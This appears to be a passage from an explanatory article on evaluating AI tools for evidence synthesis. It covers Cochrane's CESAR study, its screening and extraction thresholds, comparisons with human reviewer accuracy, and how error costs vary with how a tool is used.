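3. how well it performed, and whether that could change over time
4. whether the team has the skills, money and support to use it
5. its documentation and legal terms, including what happens to uploaded files

Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, explain the second item with two medical students. Kai scored 95% in the final exam after seeing a leaked copy, and Ren scored 68% without seeing one. Most people would trust Ren's knowledge more. A tool's high score is similarly hard to trust if the tool has already seen the test papers, and users of a commercial language model usually can't find out whether it has.

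After going through the five areas, users decide whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations, or not proceed. Reasons not to proceed include no published validation in a relevant context, reliance on only the developer's studies, and no way to audit the output. Flemyng reports in *Right tool, right job* that the current recommendation for every tool based on a language model is to proceed with mitigations.

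Mitigation takes two main forms. In *verification*, a person reads the whole output and corrects it, which suits a draft protocol. In *validation within the review*, the team measures the tool's performance on part of its own material and uses the tool for the rest only if it does well enough. Thomas and Hair put screening, data extraction and quality assessment in the second group.

A single review may include too few relevant studies to test a tool well. If a review has 30 relevant studies and the tool finds them all, it could still be missing up to 10% of relevant studies in general, as with a clean sample of 30 claims.

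*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out a joint position adopted in November 2025 by four organisations that publish reviews, namely Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review, and they remain responsible for the result. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, but generally needn't report a spelling checker. The statement also recommends considering independent evaluations where they exist. It supports the aims of RAISE, but this isn't an outside endorsement because nine of its 13 authors also wrote RAISE.

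Neither document sets a pass mark. Cochrane has had to choose one for its own study of AI tools.

### The CESAR study

The study is called CESAR, for Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods. Its design comes from adaptive platform trials, which medical researchers used during the COVID-19 pandemic to compare several treatments with one shared control group. They could drop a failing treatment and add a new one without restarting the trial. Gartlehner argues in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that this design suits AI because the results of a conventional evaluation may be out of date before anyone uses them.

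Developers proposed 48 tools. Cochrane shortlisted nine, then removed two that lacked publicly available evaluations. It chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge and kept the other five in reserve. The selection isn't an endorsement, since it relied on information from the developers.

*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test AI tools on 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The tools will screen abstracts and full papers and extract data, either alone or assisting people. The study will compare both approaches with the traditional method, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently. It will also record how long each task takes and how usable people find the tools.

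To measure stability, the team runs each fully automated task ten times in one day and compares recall across the runs. This shows how much recall varies at random, but not how an update a month later would affect it.

The most unusual part is tracing how errors affect a review's meta-analyses and certainty ratings. The team classes an error as major if it could lead to a wrong conclusion when left uncorrected. A tool might get the participant count slightly wrong in five trials without affecting the result, or swap the two groups in one large trial and reverse it. Gartlehner says that many people accept AI because they assume its errors won't change a review's conclusions, but that nobody has measured how often they do.

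Flemyng published these thresholds in June 2026:

| Measure | Lower bound | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Screening full papers: specificity | 50% | 60% |
| Extraction: sensitivity | 92% | 97% |
| Extraction: major errors | 3% | 2% |
| Usability score | 57 | 75 |

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that the tool rejects. For both measures, the study drops a tool if it scores below the lower bound, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below the target. A tool that scored 93% for extraction, with an interval from 90% to 96%, would therefore be dropped.

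The rule for major errors is harder to interpret. The published table again applies the upper end of the interval, but for errors that is the pessimistic end. Taken literally, the rule would fail a tool with no major errors unless the test covered at least 183 items. The intended rule probably uses the lower end.

Two months earlier, Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* had given a lower bound of 90% and a target of 98% for extraction sensitivity, and a target of 2.5% for major errors. The same slides disclose that RTI International, one of his two listed affiliations, made an equity investment in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal ties to either tool. Still, it would help if the graders didn't know which tool produced each output.

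Cochrane was aiming for interim analyses in mid-2026 and results later that year. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner works, lists 30 November as the project's end date. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Would people pass?

The human-only teams in the 2025 extraction study would have failed CESAR's test, and so would AI with a human checker. Their sensitivities were 86.5% and 89.4%, below both the 92% bound and the earlier 90% bound. Their major error rates were 2.7% and 2.5%, under the 3% bound. Gartlehner and colleagues give confidence intervals of 2.4% to 3.1% and 2.2% to 2.8% for these error rates. The intervals would just have met the April target but not the June one, assuming the study uses the lower end.

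People would do better on the screening bound. The position statement estimates that one person screening abstracts wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies, a sensitivity of 87%. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the otto-SR paper, reports tests in which pairs of human reviewers reached 81.7%. Both figures are above 80% but well short of the 95% target.

This comparison assumes that CESAR measures extraction sensitivity the same way the 2025 study did. That is likely, since Gartlehner leads both, but not confirmed. The two might differ on whether a wrong value counts as found or missed, but that would hardly matter because only about 1% of the values people entered were wrong. Counting all of those as found would raise people's sensitivity to roughly 87.5%. A more lenient rule for incomplete answers could make a bigger difference.

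The answer key also affects how well people score. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the preprint of the 2025 study, calls its standard "enhanced human data extraction", so ordinary human work could fall short of it. If CESAR instead treated its human-only arm as correct, people would score 100% by definition.

People miss the sensitivity limits but meet the 3% error limit largely because the two were set differently. Gartlehner based the error limit on what people and AI had achieved in 2025. The sensitivity limits came from a survey of what people expect, reported in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025). The 92 respondents, people with an interest in the subject, typically expected 95% accuracy for data extraction and 90% for judging the risk of bias. CESAR set its lower bounds at the level that three-quarters of the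 answers exceeded, and its targets at the level that only a quarter exceeded.

A survey is a reasonable way to find out what would make reviewers trust a tool, but it can't establish what is achievable or safe. The respondents were volunteers, and some were confused about what precision and recall meant in the questions. They may also have overrated human work. Cochrane observed in 2025 that people tend to assume humans are 100% accurate. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, put the share of extracted items containing errors at around 15%, with most errors minor.

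There is a good argument for holding AI to a higher standard than people. A reviewer who overlooks a footnote damages one review, but a tool that misreads a certain table layout may do so in every review with that layout. People who check the tool's work will miss some of these errors, and a mistake repeated across many reviews could make the reviews' conclusions agree for the wrong reason.

Rejecting a tool doesn't eliminate errors, because people still have to do the work and they make errors too. At the rates in the 2025 study, people working alone would miss about 135 of every 1,000 data items, and AI with a human checker would miss about 106. A rule that allows only 80 misses per 1,000 would reject the AI-assisted method and leave reviewers with the method that misses more. They would also lose the time that AI assistance saves.

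For most uses, a tool is better judged against whatever it would replace, as long as the comparison covers the whole process, including any human check. Errors that repeat justify a stricter standard, but an overall percentage doesn't separate them from scattered ones, so testers would have to check whether a tool's errors cluster in certain fields, layouts or languages. CESAR's human-only arm should also show whether the thresholds are realistic. If experienced Cochrane teams also fall below 92%, Cochrane will have to lower the bound or explain why it still accepts their work.

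### What an error costs

An error rate that is harmless in one use can be unacceptable in another, depending on how much damage an error does and how likely somebody is to catch it first.

Suppose a researcher uses a tool that finds 80% of relevant studies, CESAR's lower bound for screening, to get a feel for the literature before writing a review protocol. The formal search should find the studies the tool misses, so the likely harm is some wasted time or a poorly framed question. According to Cochrane, the 2026 version of RAISE rates search agents such as Elicit and Undermind as acceptable for this purpose but says not to use them for the formal search.

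Now suppose a team uses the same tool to screen abstracts for a review that will inform national policy. Flemyng and Lenkewitz describe a similar case, a regularly updated review, done under time pressure, of ways to reduce the health effects of climate change. If 100 studies are relevant and the tool decides alone, it will discard 20 of them. Reviewers probably won't notice, because they rarely go back to rejected abstracts. If the 20 include the main trial showing that a measure does harm, a government could adopt that measure nationwide.

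The tool could still be useful in that review as a second screener. A person working alone would miss about 13 of the 100 studies. If the team keeps every study that either the person or the tool selects, and their mistakes are unrelated, the team would miss 0.13 × 0.20 = 2.6%, or two or three studies. The real loss would probably be higher, since a vague abstract can mislead both. The team would also have more papers to read. In the pancreatic cancer review, the AI selected 251 abstracts, compared with 89 in the original human review.

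A team that lets the tool decide alone should at least screen a random sample of the abstracts the tool rejected. If 20 of 3,000 rejected abstracts are relevant, a sample of 300 will contain two of them on average, but about 12% of the time it will contain none.
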